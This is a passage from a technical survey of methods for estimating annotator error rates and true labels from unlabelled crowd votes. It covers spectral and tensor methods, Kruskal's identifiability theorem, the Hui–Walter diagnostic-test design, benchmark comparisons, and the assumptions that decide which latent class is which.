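This falls slowly as the crowd grows. Ghosh and colleagues do better on new items by using the spectral labels to estimate each rater's accuracy, then weighting each vote by the log-odds of that accuracy. If every estimate is within a small $\alpha$ of the true accuracy, the chance of mislabelling a new item is below $\exp\left(-\tfrac12(\bar\nu-24\alpha)M\right)$. This bound has an exponential rate, like the one for known accuracies.

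A malicious rater who must vote with some fixed accuracy does the most harm to these estimates by guessing. A rater who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. Raters who coordinate their votes are more dangerous. If $B$ of them collude against $M_g$ honest raters, the bound on the share of wrong labels rises by $6B/(\bar\nu M_g)$, where $\bar\nu$ is now the honest raters' average. If the honest raters are 80% accurate, three colluders for every hundred honest raters add 50 percentage points to the bound, which makes the guarantee no better than guessing. The method may still perform well then, but the theorem does not show that it will.

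### The Spectral Meta-Learner

Parisi and colleagues allow sensitivity and specificity to differ, and turn the eigenvector of the annotators' covariance matrix into a way of labelling items. Their Spectral Meta-Learner has four steps:

1. Compute the covariance of every pair of annotators from their votes.
2. Replace the diagonal. An annotator's covariance with themselves is the variance of their votes, which includes their own errors and doesn't fit the rank-one pattern. The method finds numbers $t_i$ that make $t_i+t_j$ as close as possible to $\log|c_{ij}|$ over all pairs, and puts $e^{2t_i}$ on the diagonal. With three annotators, this is the triplet formula.
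3. Compute the leading eigenvector $v$, choosing its sign on the assumption that most annotators are better than chance.
4. Label each item with the sign of $\sum_i v_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is annotator $i$'s vote.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix matters when the crowd is small. For annotators who are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, the leading eigenvector of the uncorrected matrix has entries in the ratio 0.80 : 0.76 : 0.62, whereas the true ratio is 0.8 : 0.6 : 0.4. This eigenvector ranks the annotators correctly but understates the differences between them. Correcting the diagonal makes little difference in a large crowd of informative annotators.

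The weights in the last step approximate the optimal log-odds weights, which are nearly proportional to $\delta$ for annotators close to chance but rise much faster than $\delta$ for very accurate ones. Five annotators who are 60% accurate have a combined informedness of 1.0, enough to outvote one who is 95% accurate and has 0.9. With log-odds weights, it would take eight. Parisi and colleagues suggest using the method's labels to initialize EM, which can then correct the weights.

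They first tested the method on simulated votes from 100 independent classifiers on 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly from 30% to 80%. The best classifier had the largest eigenvector entry in at least 80% of runs, and one of the five largest in over 99%. They also replaced a third of the classifiers with a "cartel" whose votes were aimed at a different set of labels, unrelated to the true ones. A cartel adds a second component to the covariance matrix. It does not affect the leading eigenvector if its total squared informedness about its own target labels is smaller than the other classifiers' about the true labels, whereas majority voting counts the cartel's votes in full.

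The tests on real data used 33 standard machine-learning algorithms and 17 two-class datasets, from breast cancer diagnosis to stock prices. Each algorithm trained on its own sample of labelled examples, and the method was given only their predictions on new examples. In 13 of the datasets, the algorithm that the eigenvector ranked first was typically among the three best. The worst result was on an abalone dataset, where it was typically eighth. EM's median balanced accuracy was at least as high starting from the spectral labels as from the majority labels on every dataset. The difference was greatest where many algorithms were near chance, including two of the stock-market datasets, because EM sometimes produced very poor labels there when it started from the majority labels.

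A covariance matrix that looks close to rank one is weak evidence of independent errors. Parisi and colleagues say a census dataset roughly satisfies their assumptions and a music dataset violates them, because many algorithms made identical mistakes on the music data. But the leading eigenvalue accounts for 78% of the total for the music data and only 70% for the census data. Their direct measure of dependence, averaged over the classifiers, is almost the same for both.

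### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, each pair of annotators $m$ and $\ell$ has a $K\times K$ table showing how often $m$ reports class $j$ while $\ell$ reports class $k$. This table equals $A_m D A_\ell^\top$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of class prevalences. Pairs are more practical than triples because, according to Ibrahim et al. (2019), estimating three-way frequencies takes at least about $K$ times as many jointly labelled items as estimating pairwise frequencies to the same precision.

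Each report $j$ by annotator $m$ corresponds to a vector whose coordinate for class $k$ is $\sqrt{d(k)}\,A_m(j,k)$. The inner product of two annotators' vectors is the frequency of that pair of reports. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so the pair tables can't determine the vectors' orientation. With two classes, the rotation has one free angle, which corresponds to the trade-off between crowds A and B. The number of free angles rises to six with four classes.

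The requirement that no coordinate be negative limits the rotation. A report that some annotator gives only to items of class $k$ has a vector that lies along axis $k$. If every class has such a report, any rotation that does more than rename the classes makes some coordinate negative. This is why Ibrahim and colleagues require a near-perfect expert for each class. The experts may be different people, and nobody needs to know who they are.

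The paper's algorithm, MultiSPA, identifies the experts' reports while it runs. To estimate annotator $m$'s confusion matrix, it takes the items that another annotator labelled $k$ and records the distribution of $m$'s reports on them, repeating this for each other annotator and each class $k$. If the other annotator is an expert on class $k$, all those items belong to class $k$, and the distribution is a column of $m$'s confusion matrix. Distributions based on less reliable annotators are mixtures of the columns, so the true columns are the corners of the set of recorded distributions. The algorithm picks the longest distribution vector, removes its direction from all the others, picks the longest remainder, and continues until it has $K$ columns. After doing this for every annotator, it matches the class names across annotators and solves for the prevalences.

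The theorem for imperfect experts requires, for each class $k$, an annotator $t$ with

$$A_t(k,k)\ge(1-\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K}A_t(k,j).$$

An expert may miss many items of class $k$ but must rarely give that label to anything else. The error in the estimated confusion matrix grows with $\epsilon$ and, separately, with the sampling error in the pair tables. In crowd A, the best annotator is 90% accurate, so $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Annotator 2 says "positive" on 74% of the items this annotator calls positive, and MultiSPA takes that as annotator 2's sensitivity, which is actually 80%. MultiSPA would give the same estimate for crowd B, where it would be correct, because the two crowds have the same pair tables.

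A larger crowd is more likely to contain the necessary experts, but the crowd size required can grow quickly. If annotators' reports are scattered at random over the possible vectors, as Ibrahim and colleagues assume, halving the permitted distance from a perfect expert multiplies the required crowd by four for two classes and by 64 for four classes. They also prove identifiability under a weaker condition, "sufficiently scattered", which only requires the vectors to spread widely enough around the edges of the nonnegative region. Under the same kind of random model, halving the tolerance for this condition multiplies the required crowd by four, regardless of the number of classes.

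The weaker condition must hold separately in two groups of annotators with no members in common. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that each group must then contain specialists for all the classes, which may be hard to arrange. Their method needs only one group, but it requires a table for every pair, including each annotator paired with themselves. Nobody can observe an annotator's table with themselves, because it would take two independent judgments of each item by the same annotator. Ibrahim and Fu calculate it from three tables, which pair the annotator with each of two others and those two with each other, much as the triplet formula fills in the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

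Ibrahim and colleagues compared these methods on labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The table shows the percentage of items each method mislabelled. Ghosh and colleagues' method handles only two classes, so it has no result for the last two datasets.

| | TREC | Bluebird | RTE | Web | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 34.9 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 17.9 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 43.0 | 27.8 | 49.1 | – | – |
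| MultiSPA | 31.5 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| EM, started from majority labels | 30.0 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| EM, started from MultiSPA | 29.8 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 16.1 |

The method of Ghosh and colleagues does worse than majority voting on all three datasets it can handle. MultiSPA beats majority voting on all five datasets, but EM started from the majority labels does about as well as EM started from MultiSPA. The starting point mattered far more in a test with machine classifiers that each labelled a random half of the items. On a four-class dataset of nursery-school applications, majority voting mislabelled 4.8% of items. EM mislabelled 4.4% when started from MultiSPA and 66% when started from the majority labels.

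## Three-way agreement and tensor decomposition

Tables of three annotators' joint votes contain the information that tables of two annotators' votes lack, but in most crowdsourcing datasets any given three annotators have labeled few of the same items.

### Re-mixing a pair table

The pair table of two annotators is $S=A_1DA_2^\top$, where $D$ again holds the prevalences on its diagonal. For any invertible $K\times K$ matrix $Q$,

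$$S=A_1DA_2^\top=(A_1Q)\,(Q^{-1}DA_2^\top).$$

If the columns of $Q$ sum to one and neither factor has a negative entry, the right-hand side is another Dawid–Skene model of the same votes. In this model, annotator 1's confusion matrix is $A_1Q$, and the prevalences are the row sums of the second factor. Dividing each row of that factor by its sum gives annotator 2's confusion matrix.

If $A_1$ is invertible, choosing $Q=A_1^{-1}$ turns annotator 1's confusion matrix into that of a perfect annotator. So the votes of any two annotators are consistent with the first never making a mistake and, by the same argument, with the second never making one. For the two annotators who agree on 68% of items, this is the solution with accuracies of 100% and 68%.

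Counting parameters shows how large the ambiguity is. With two annotators, there are $(K-1)(2K+1)$ unknowns but only $K^2-1$ free frequencies, a shortfall of $K(K-1)$. The matrix $Q$ accounts for the whole shortfall, since it has $K^2$ entries and $K(K-1)$ of them remain free once its columns must sum to one. Two binary tests have five unknowns and three free frequencies, which leaves two numbers undetermined. Adding a third test makes the counts equal, with seven unknowns and seven free frequencies.

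### What the third annotator adds

The table of three annotators' votes has three indices, one for each annotator. Mathematicians call such an array a tensor, of which a matrix is the two-index case. The outer product $a\otimes b\otimes c$ of three lists is the tensor whose entry $(u,v,w)$ is $a(u)\,b(v)\,c(w)$. If every item belonged to one class, conditional independence would make the vote table a single outer product. With $K$ classes it is a sum of $K$ of them, weighted by prevalence:

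$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(k)\;A_1(:,k)\otimes A_2(:,k)\otimes A_3(:,k),$$

where $A_m(:,k)$ is column $k$ of annotator $m$'s confusion matrix. Recovering the model means splitting $T$ back into these terms.

A short calculation shows why three annotators can succeed where two fail. Let $S_+$ be the part of annotators 1 and 2's pair table that comes from items annotator 3 calls positive. Annotator 3's vote changes the mix of classes in that part but nothing else, so

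$$S_+=A_1D\,\mathrm{diag}(A_3(+,:))\,A_2^\top,\qquad S_+S^{-1}=A_1\,\mathrm{diag}(A_3(+,:))\,A_1^{-1}.$$

The prevalences and annotator 2's confusion matrix cancel in the product $S_+S^{-1}$. Its eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries sum to one, are the columns of annotator 1's confusion matrix. Its eigenvalues are the probabilities that annotator 3 says "positive" for each true class.

In crowd A, whose annotators are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate,

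$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.37&0.13\\0.13&0.37\end{pmatrix},\quad S_+=\begin{pmatrix}0.255&0.075\\0.055&0.115\end{pmatrix},\quad S_+S^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.705&-0.045\\0.045&0.295\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last matrix has eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3 and eigenvectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are the correct values for annotators 3 and 1, respectively. Crowd B has the same $S$, but its $S_+S^{-1}$ has eigenvalues 0.66 and 0.25 and eigenvectors (0.82, 0.18) and (0, 1), which match crowd B's true rates. The decomposition still doesn't determine which eigenvector belongs to which class.

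The calculation fails if annotator 1 or 2 guesses, because $S$ then has no inverse. It also fails if annotator 3 guesses, because the two eigenvalues are then equal and every vector is an eigenvector.

### Kruskal's theorem

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal found a more general condition in the 1970s. It uses what is now known as the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The ordinary rank only requires one such set to exist. Let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the Kruskal ranks of the three confusion matrices. If every class has positive prevalence and

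$$r_1+r_2+r_3\ge 2K+2,$$

then the vote table determines the prevalences and all three confusion matrices, up to renaming the classes.

An invertible $K\times K$ matrix has Kruskal rank $K$, so the ranks of three such matrices add up to $3K$. This meets Kruskal's requirement of at least $2K+2$ whenever there are two or more classes. The eigenvector calculation requires only two invertible matrices and a third in which no two columns are the same. Their ranks are $K$, $K$ and at least 2, so they also meet the requirement. Kruskal's theorem also covers cases where that calculation is unavailable. For example, with five classes, three annotators whose matrices each have Kruskal rank 4 reach the required total of 12, although none of the matrices is invertible.

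The difference between the two kinds of rank matters in practice. Suppose an anaesthetist rates patients in categories 3 and 4 identically. Two columns of the confusion matrix are then the same, so its ordinary rank is at most 3 and its Kruskal rank is 1. If two colleagues have invertible matrices, the three Kruskal ranks add up to 9, below the required 10. The model is in fact unidentifiable here, because the anaesthetist's ratings don't distinguish category 3 from category 4. Only the two colleagues' ratings can separate those categories, and their corresponding columns can be re-mixed.

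In their survey, Ibrahim and colleagues give the version for $M$ annotators, in which the Kruskal ranks must sum to at least $2K+M-1$. With two classes, an annotator who guesses has rank 1 and any other annotator has rank 2, so the condition holds exactly when at least three annotators are not guessing, no matter how many others are.

### Generic identifiability and its exceptions

The statistician Leo Goodman described a model that is not identifiable even though it has fewer unknowns (14) than free frequencies (15). It has three classes and four yes/no variables, such as four tests given to patients who are healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. The vote distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings produce the same typical distribution in that set.

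Allman, Matias and Rhodes, in *Identifiability of latent class models with many observed variables*, extend Kruskal's theorem to cases like this by grouping. They divide the annotators into three groups and treat each group's combined votes as one report. Two yes/no tests become one test with four possible results. A group with $\kappa$ possible results normally has Kruskal rank $\min(K,\kappa)$, so the model is generically identifiable if

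$$\min(K,\kappa_1)+\min(K,\kappa_2)+\min(K,\kappa_3)\ge 2K+2.$$

Four yes/no tests can be split into groups of two, one and one, which for three classes gives 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, short of the required 8. A fifth test allows groups of two, two and one, which gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In general, $2\lceil\log_2K\rceil+1$ yes/no tests are enough, or nine tests for ten classes. An earlier result by Elmore, Hall and Neeman guaranteed identifiability only with on the order of $K\log K$ tests. If annotators can report as many labels as there are classes, three annotators are enough.

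The exceptions have zero volume because they satisfy polynomial equations that most parameters do not. In one exception, every annotator treats two classes the same, so prevalence can shift from one class to the other without changing the distribution of votes. Allman and colleagues argue that identifiability outside these exceptions is what practitioners need, since data drawn from a typical model will not come from an exception. Their result also holds when the prevalences are fixed in advance, such as at $1/K$. This case needed a separate proof because fixing some parameters confines the model to a set of zero volume, which could have consisted entirely of exceptions. Both results require the number of classes to be known.

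The argument is less reassuring if annotators are not typical. A worker who clicks at random is one of the exceptions, and crowds do contain such workers. Annotators who are close to an exception also cause problems when data are finite. If annotator 3 in crowd A were 51% accurate, the eigenvalues would be 0.51 and 0.49. The exact vote table would still determine everything, but small sampling errors would be enough to make the estimated eigenvectors badly wrong.

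### A second population in place of a third test

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) sets out a two-population design that is equivalent to a three-way table. The population a person comes from serves as the third annotator's vote. Because prevalence differs between the populations, knowing a person's population gives information about whether they are ill.

Requiring each test to have the same error rates in both populations is then a conditional independence assumption, meaning that once a person's true state is known, knowing their population must not help predict either test result. This assumption makes up for the missing third test, because if error rates could vary between populations, a second population would add five unknowns and only three frequencies.

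Hui and Walter used the design to compare two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One sample was 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, and the other was 1,322 people from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. The tests agreed on 542 and 1,254 of them. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%, and the error rates, with standard errors in brackets, were as follows:

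| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 0.7% (0.4) | 3.4% (0.7) |
| Tine | 1.6% (0.6) | 3.1% (0.6) |

Replacing $S_+$ and $S$ in the eigenvector calculation with the two populations' tables gives the same Mantoux rates.

Hui and Walter compared the false-negative rates with those found in 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture, which were 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine. The differences were well within sampling error. This is encouraging, but the 362 patients come from the same published study as the sanatorium sample and provide no information about false positives. The example was also easy, because the prevalences are so far apart that simply treating the Mantoux test as correct gives the Tine test error rates of 1.7% and 3.4%. Hui and Walter also expected independent errors from tests with unrelated bases, such as an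 X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.

The assumption of equal error rates is easy to break. Hui and Walter suggest using age groups as the two populations, but Walter and Irwig point out that breast tissue changes with age, so mammography's error rates may change too. Suppose two tests have a specificity of 95% in both populations. Their sensitivity is 90% in a hospital, where half the patients are ill, but 70% in the general population, where 10% are ill and cases are milder. Even with unlimited data, the method estimates a sensitivity of 92% for both populations, higher than either true value, and a prevalence of 5.6% in the general population. The six unknowns can match the six frequencies exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

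With more tests, fewer populations are needed. For $R$ tests with constant error rates, counting unknowns gives a minimum of $R/(2^{R-1}-1)$ populations, which is two for two tests and one for three.

### Class imbalance from third moments

For two classes, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, reduce the three-way problem to finding one number. The covariances already give each annotator's informedness multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on the class imbalance $b$. Write $v_i=\sqrt{1-b^2}\,\delta_i$ for this product. If $b$ is known, as it may be for a disease with a well-studied prevalence, then $v_i$ and annotator $i$'s average vote $\mu_i$ determine the sensitivity and specificity:

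$$\psi_i=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mu_i+v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1-b}{1+b}}\Big),\qquad \eta_i=\tfrac12\Big(1-\mu_i+v_i\sqrt{\tfrac{1+b}{1-b}}\Big).$$

To find $b$, they subtract each annotator's average from their votes and average the product over three annotators. Under conditional independence, this third moment is

$$T_{ijk}=-2b(1-b^2)\,\delta_i\delta_j\delta_k=\alpha\,v_iv_jv_k,\qquad \alpha=\frac{-2b}{\sqrt{1-b^2}},$$

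so dividing it by $v_iv_jv_k$ gives $\alpha$, and $b=-\alpha/\sqrt{4+\alpha^2}$.

For example, crowds A and B both have $v = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4)$, whose entries multiply to 0.192. In crowd A, the third moment is zero, so $b=0$ and the classes are balanced. In crowd B, it is −0.0864, so $\alpha=-0.45$ and $b=0.22$, which means 61% of items are positive. The formulas then give annotator 1 a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 100%.

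With more than three annotators, Jaffe and colleagues choose the $\alpha$ that best fits all the triples. The error in $b$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, the same rate as if the true labels could be counted. But the number of items needed depends strongly on the annotators' accuracy. For crowd B, it takes about 540 items for the third moment to differ from zero by two standard errors. If every $v_i$ were 0.2, the same imbalance would give a third moment of −0.0036, and it would take about 309,000 items.

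Their second method tries each value of $b$ in turn, computes the sensitivities and specificities from the formulas, and keeps the value that makes the votes most probable. In their tests it was at least as accurate as the third-moment method. Once the sensitivities and specificities are known, the Spectral Meta-Learner can use exact weights instead of approximate ones.

Jaffe and colleagues extend the approach to more than two classes by turning the problem into several two-class problems. This recovers the prevalences and the diagonal of each confusion matrix, but they prove that the averages and covariances of the two-class votes do not, in general, determine the off-diagonal entries, which describe how an annotator's mistakes are spread over the wrong labels.

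### Tensor decomposition followed by EM

Zhang and colleagues estimate full confusion matrices for any number of classes. They avoid tables of three individuals, which are often nearly empty. One of their datasets has 762 workers, who form about 73 million possible triples, and fewer than five labels per item. Their algorithm has seven steps:

1. Split the annotators at random into three groups and average the votes within each group. A vote for class $j$ counts as a list with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.
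2. Use the pair tables between groups to translate the first two groups' votes into the terms of the third. After this linear correction, all three groups have the same average vote on items of class $k$. It is a list $\mu_k$, the $k$-th column of the third group's averaged confusion matrix. The pair and triple averages of the corrected votes are then
$$M_2=\sum_k d(k)\,\mu_k\otimes\mu_k,\qquad M_3=\sum_k d(k)\,\mu_k\otimes\mu_k\otimes\mu_k.$$
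3. Whiten the data, which means finding a matrix $W$ with $W^\top M_2W=I$. In these new coordinates, the vectors $\sqrt{d(k)}\,W^\top\mu_k$ are perpendicular and have length one.
4. Find those vectors with the tensor power method. Start from a random unit vector $u$, multiply the whitened $M_3$ by $u$ along two of its three indices, rescale the result to length one, and repeat until it stops changing. Subtract the component found and search for the next.
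5. Undo the whitening to obtain the columns $\mu_k$ and the prevalences, and name each column after its largest entry. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each group in the third position.
6. Compare each annotator's votes with the average of a group they don't belong to, and solve for that annotator's confusion matrix.
7. Run at least one round of EM from these estimates.

Steps 3 and 4 use the third-order table to find the rotation that pairwise agreement can't determine. After whitening, $M_2$ is the identity matrix, which is the same in every direction and so can't identify the class vectors. Each step of the power method squares the vector's components along the class directions, up to constants. With two balanced classes, if one component starts at 0.75 times the other, the ratio falls to 0.56, 0.32, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.0001 in five steps.

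The guarantee requires every class and every annotator to appear in the data, and each group's averaged confusion matrix to be invertible. On average, each group must also give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, though individual annotators may guess or do worse. Finally, $\bar D$, which measures how well the crowd separates the two classes it finds hardest to tell apart, must be positive. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between annotators' label distributions for those two classes, weighted by how often each annotator labels an item. With two classes, an annotator who labels every item with 80% accuracy contributes 0.83 to this average, while one who is 60% accurate contributes 0.08.

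For the first six steps to estimate every entry of every confusion matrix to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, it is enough for the number of items to be of the order

$$\frac{K^5\log((K+M)/\gamma)}{\epsilon^2\,s^2\,d_{\min}^2\,\sigma^{13}}.$$

Here $s$ is the smallest share of items that any annotator labels, $d_{\min}$ is the lowest prevalence, and $\sigma$ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the groups' pair tables. That singular value is near zero when the groups barely distinguish some classes. If these estimates are accurate enough and no confusion-matrix entry is below some $\rho>0$, a single round of EM labels every item correctly with probability at least $1-\gamma$. This needs on the order of $\log(1/\rho)\log(KN/\gamma)/\bar D$ annotators and enough items. No method can manage with far fewer annotators, because with $1/(4\bar D)$ or fewer,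 every method mislabels at least a constant fraction of items in the worst case.

The required number of items is impractically large. With two balanced classes and groups that are 80% accurate on average, $\sigma$ is 0.18, and $1/\sigma^{13}$ alone is about five billion. Zhang and colleagues say these constants might be improvable, and their simulations succeed with much less data. They generated 1,000 two-class items and 100 workers whose accuracy on each class was drawn uniformly from 30% to 90%. When each worker labelled a fifth of the items, the algorithm mislabelled 7.64% of them, compared with 7.65% for EM started from majority labels and 18.85% for majority voting.

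Starting EM from the spectral estimate instead of the majority labels mostly saved iterations. After one round, the total squared error in the confusion matrices was 0.97 with the spectral start and 5.91 with the majority-label start. After ten rounds, it was 0.96 with both.

### Error rates on real datasets

Three of the Mechanical Turk datasets from the earlier comparison have become standard tests of these methods. In Bluebird, 39 workers each judged the species of the bird in 108 photographs. In RTE, 164 workers decided whether one sentence follows from another, with ten labels for each of 800 items. In TREC, 762 workers assessed 19,033 documents for a search-engine evaluation. The table gives the percentage of items each method mislabelled, as collected by Ibrahim and colleagues, and its running time on TREC.

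| | TREC | Bluebird | RTE | Time on TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 34.9 | 21.3 | 10.3 | – |
| Plain EM | 30.0 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 3 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 29.6 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 920 seconds |
| Factorization of all pair tables | 29.2 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 537 seconds |
| Factorization of all three-way tables | – | 12.0 | – | – |
| Minimax entropy | 30.9 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 352 seconds |

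Almost all the improvement over majority voting comes from estimating the annotators' error rates, which plain EM already does. The methods with identifiability guarantees label at most one more item correctly than plain EM on Bluebird and one more on RTE. On TREC they gain 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points but take more than 150 times as long. Zhang and colleagues also tested two datasets with more than two classes, where estimating full confusion matrices should help most. Plain EM did slightly better on both, with error rates of 16.7% against 16.9% on dog breeds and 15.7% against 15.9% on web search results. Reported baselines can differ by more than these amounts. For majority voting on Bluebird, Zhang and colleagues report an error of 24.1%, which is three more mislabeled photographs than in the table.

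Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from such results that methods with identifiability guarantees consistently work well, but the evidence for this is thin. The best method on Bluebird is minimax entropy, which chooses labels so that the workers' answers look as little like random noise as possible and has no such guarantee. The spectral method of Ghosh and colleagues mislabels 49% of the items in RTE, despite having an identifiability guarantee under the one-coin model.

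The theory also suggests that the gain over plain EM should be small. Kruskal's theorem is about the model, and plain EM fits the same model as Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, so both return the same labels if they reach the global maximum of the likelihood. A better starting point can keep EM from settling at a lower local maximum, as with the nursery-school applications, but on these datasets the majority labels were already a good enough start. Nobody has yet worked out exactly when majority labels are good enough, and Zhang and colleagues list this as an open problem.

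## Better than chance: deciding which class is which

Three annotators' joint votes can determine every confusion matrix and every prevalence and still leave open which latent class is "positive". The proof is short. Let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the $K$ classes, and define a new set of parameters by

$$d'(k)=d(\sigma(k)),\qquad A'_m(j,k)=A_m(j,\sigma(k)).$$

The columns of every confusion matrix move together with the prevalences, while the rows, which stand for what annotators report, stay where they are. A pattern of votes then has the frequency

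$$\sum_{k}d(\sigma(k))\prod_m A_m(v_m,\sigma(k))=\sum_{l}d(l)\prod_m A_m(v_m,l),$$

because $\sigma(k)$ runs through every class exactly once, so the two sums contain the same terms in a different order.

For example, suppose 30% of items are positive and an annotator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If the two classes are swapped, 70% of items are positive and the annotator has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 10%. In both cases the annotator calls 41% of items positive.

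Every pattern has the same frequency in both versions, so every dataset is equally likely under both. Someone who starts with even odds on the two versions still has even odds after seeing a billion unlabelled items. A probe fitted to a neural network's activations without labels has the same ambiguity.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Kruskal's theorem and its extension by Allman and colleagues need no assumption about which annotators do better than chance, because they guarantee uniqueness only up to renaming the classes. Methods that output labels do need such an assumption, and how strong it must be can depend on which annotators' errors are related.

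Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, solve this for weak supervision sources with a known dependence structure. For any two sources whose errors are unrelated, their equations give the product of the two accuracy parameters. Choosing the sign of one parameter therefore fixes the sign of every other parameter linked to it through a chain of such pairs. If all the sources are independent, only one sign has to be chosen, and assuming that the sources beat chance on average is enough to choose it.

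Dependence can also split the sources into two sets, with every source in one set dependent on every source in the other. Each set then has its own sign to choose, which gives four solutions. Assuming that every source beats chance determines both signs. Assuming only that the overall average is above chance is not enough, because one set could be reversed while the other keeps the average above chance. A single source that is independent of all the others connects the two sets and leaves only one sign to choose.

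The table lists the assumptions for two classes and, for each one, examples of crowds where it leads to the wrong answer or to no answer. Where the table shows a single accuracy for each annotator, the classes are balanced and the annotator is equally accurate on both.

| Assumption | Where it is needed | A crowd for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator beats chance | Ratner and colleagues, when the sources form separate sets | 90%, 80%, 30% |
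| Most annotators do | Parisi and colleagues, to choose the eigenvector's sign | 95%, 40%, 40% |
| The average annotator does | Gao and Zhou; Ratner and colleagues, for independent sources | 5%, 60%, 60% |
| One named annotator does | Ghosh and colleagues | Any crowd in which that annotator is reversed |
| The largest entry in each column is on the diagonal | Zhang and colleagues, for the average matrix of each group | Sensitivity 40%, specificity 90% for everyone |

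A crowd with accuracies of 95%, 40% and 40% produces the same votes as its swapped version, with accuracies of 5%, 60% and 60%. An analyst who assumes that most annotators beat chance will choose the second crowd, while one who assumes that the average accuracy is above chance will choose the first, so their labels will disagree on every item.

For independent annotators, the strongest of these assumptions is that every annotator beats chance, but the votes can sometimes contradict it. In the crowd with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 30%, two covariances are negative, which would be impossible if all three annotators beat chance. If every annotator is worse than chance, no covariance is negative, so the votes can't be used to detect that the assumption is false. If errors may be dependent, the assumption may not identify the true labels, because different candidate sets of labels can each leave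 every annotator above chance.

The diagonal condition used by Zhang and colleagues requires more than positive informedness. In the last row of the table, the column for positive items is (0.4, 0.6) and the column for negative items is (0.1, 0.9). The larger entry in both columns is "negative", so naming each class after it would label both classes negative. Comparing the two columns along the "positive" row does identify the classes. Annotators report "positive" on 40% of one class and 10% of the other, so the first class is the positive one.

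### One gold label, or a known prevalence

A gold label can replace all of these assumptions if the item is well chosen. Take three annotators who are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate on balanced classes. When all three give the same label, the odds that they are right are $9\times4\times\frac73=84$ to one. If a trusted source confirms that an item they all called positive is positive, the better-than-chance version is 84 times as probable as the reversed one. If instead annotator 1 called the item positive and the other two called it negative, its odds of being positive are 27 to 28, so learning its true label barely helps determine which version is right. With $K$ classes, an analyst needs gold items from at least $K-1$ of them and can identify the last class by elimination.

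Knowing the prevalence settles which class is which because swapping the labels changes the share of positive items from $\pi$ to $1-\pi$. It's enough to know which class is rarer. Under the one-coin model, the share of items an annotator calls positive then shows whether they are better or worse than chance. If 5% of items are positive, an annotator who is 80% accurate says "positive" on 23% of them, and one who is 20% accurate says it on 77%.

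If sensitivity and specificity can differ, the share of "positive" votes could reflect a habit of saying "positive", so the analyst has to compare the known prevalence with the one estimated from three-way votes. This comparison can't show which class is which when the two classes are the same size. With more than two classes, it can't distinguish between any that are the same size.

### Accuracy above one half is the wrong test

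Consider a disease that 5% of patients have, and four tests for it:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Slightly reversed | 2% | 96% | 91.3% | −0.02 |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Over-sensitive | 95% | 40% | 42.8% | 0.35 |

The test that is always negative has the highest accuracy but provides no information. Its result is equally likely whether or not the patient is ill, so under Bayes' rule the odds of disease don't change. The over-sensitive test is wrong more often than right, yet a positive result raises the odds of disease by more than half. With three independent tests like it, an analyst who chose between the two versions by raw accuracy would choose the reversed one, because swapping the classes raises each test's apparent accuracy from 42.8% to 57.2%. Choosing by informedness, or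 equivalently by Parisi and colleagues' balanced accuracy, avoids this mistake.

With more classes, "better than chance" has two meanings that come apart. Suppose annotators facing a four-option question choose the right answer 30% of the time, one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time and the other two 15% each. They beat the 25% they would get by guessing, but more votes only make the wrong answer's victory more certain. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound for $N$ independent votes. If the right answer has probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_k$, the most popular answer is right with probability at most

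$$\exp\left(-N\left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2\right).$$

Here that is 2.8% for 500 votes. A far weaker crowd can do better. If there are 100 options and annotators choose the right one 2% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other 99, a companion bound guarantees that about 5,200 votes are enough to identify the right answer with 99% probability.

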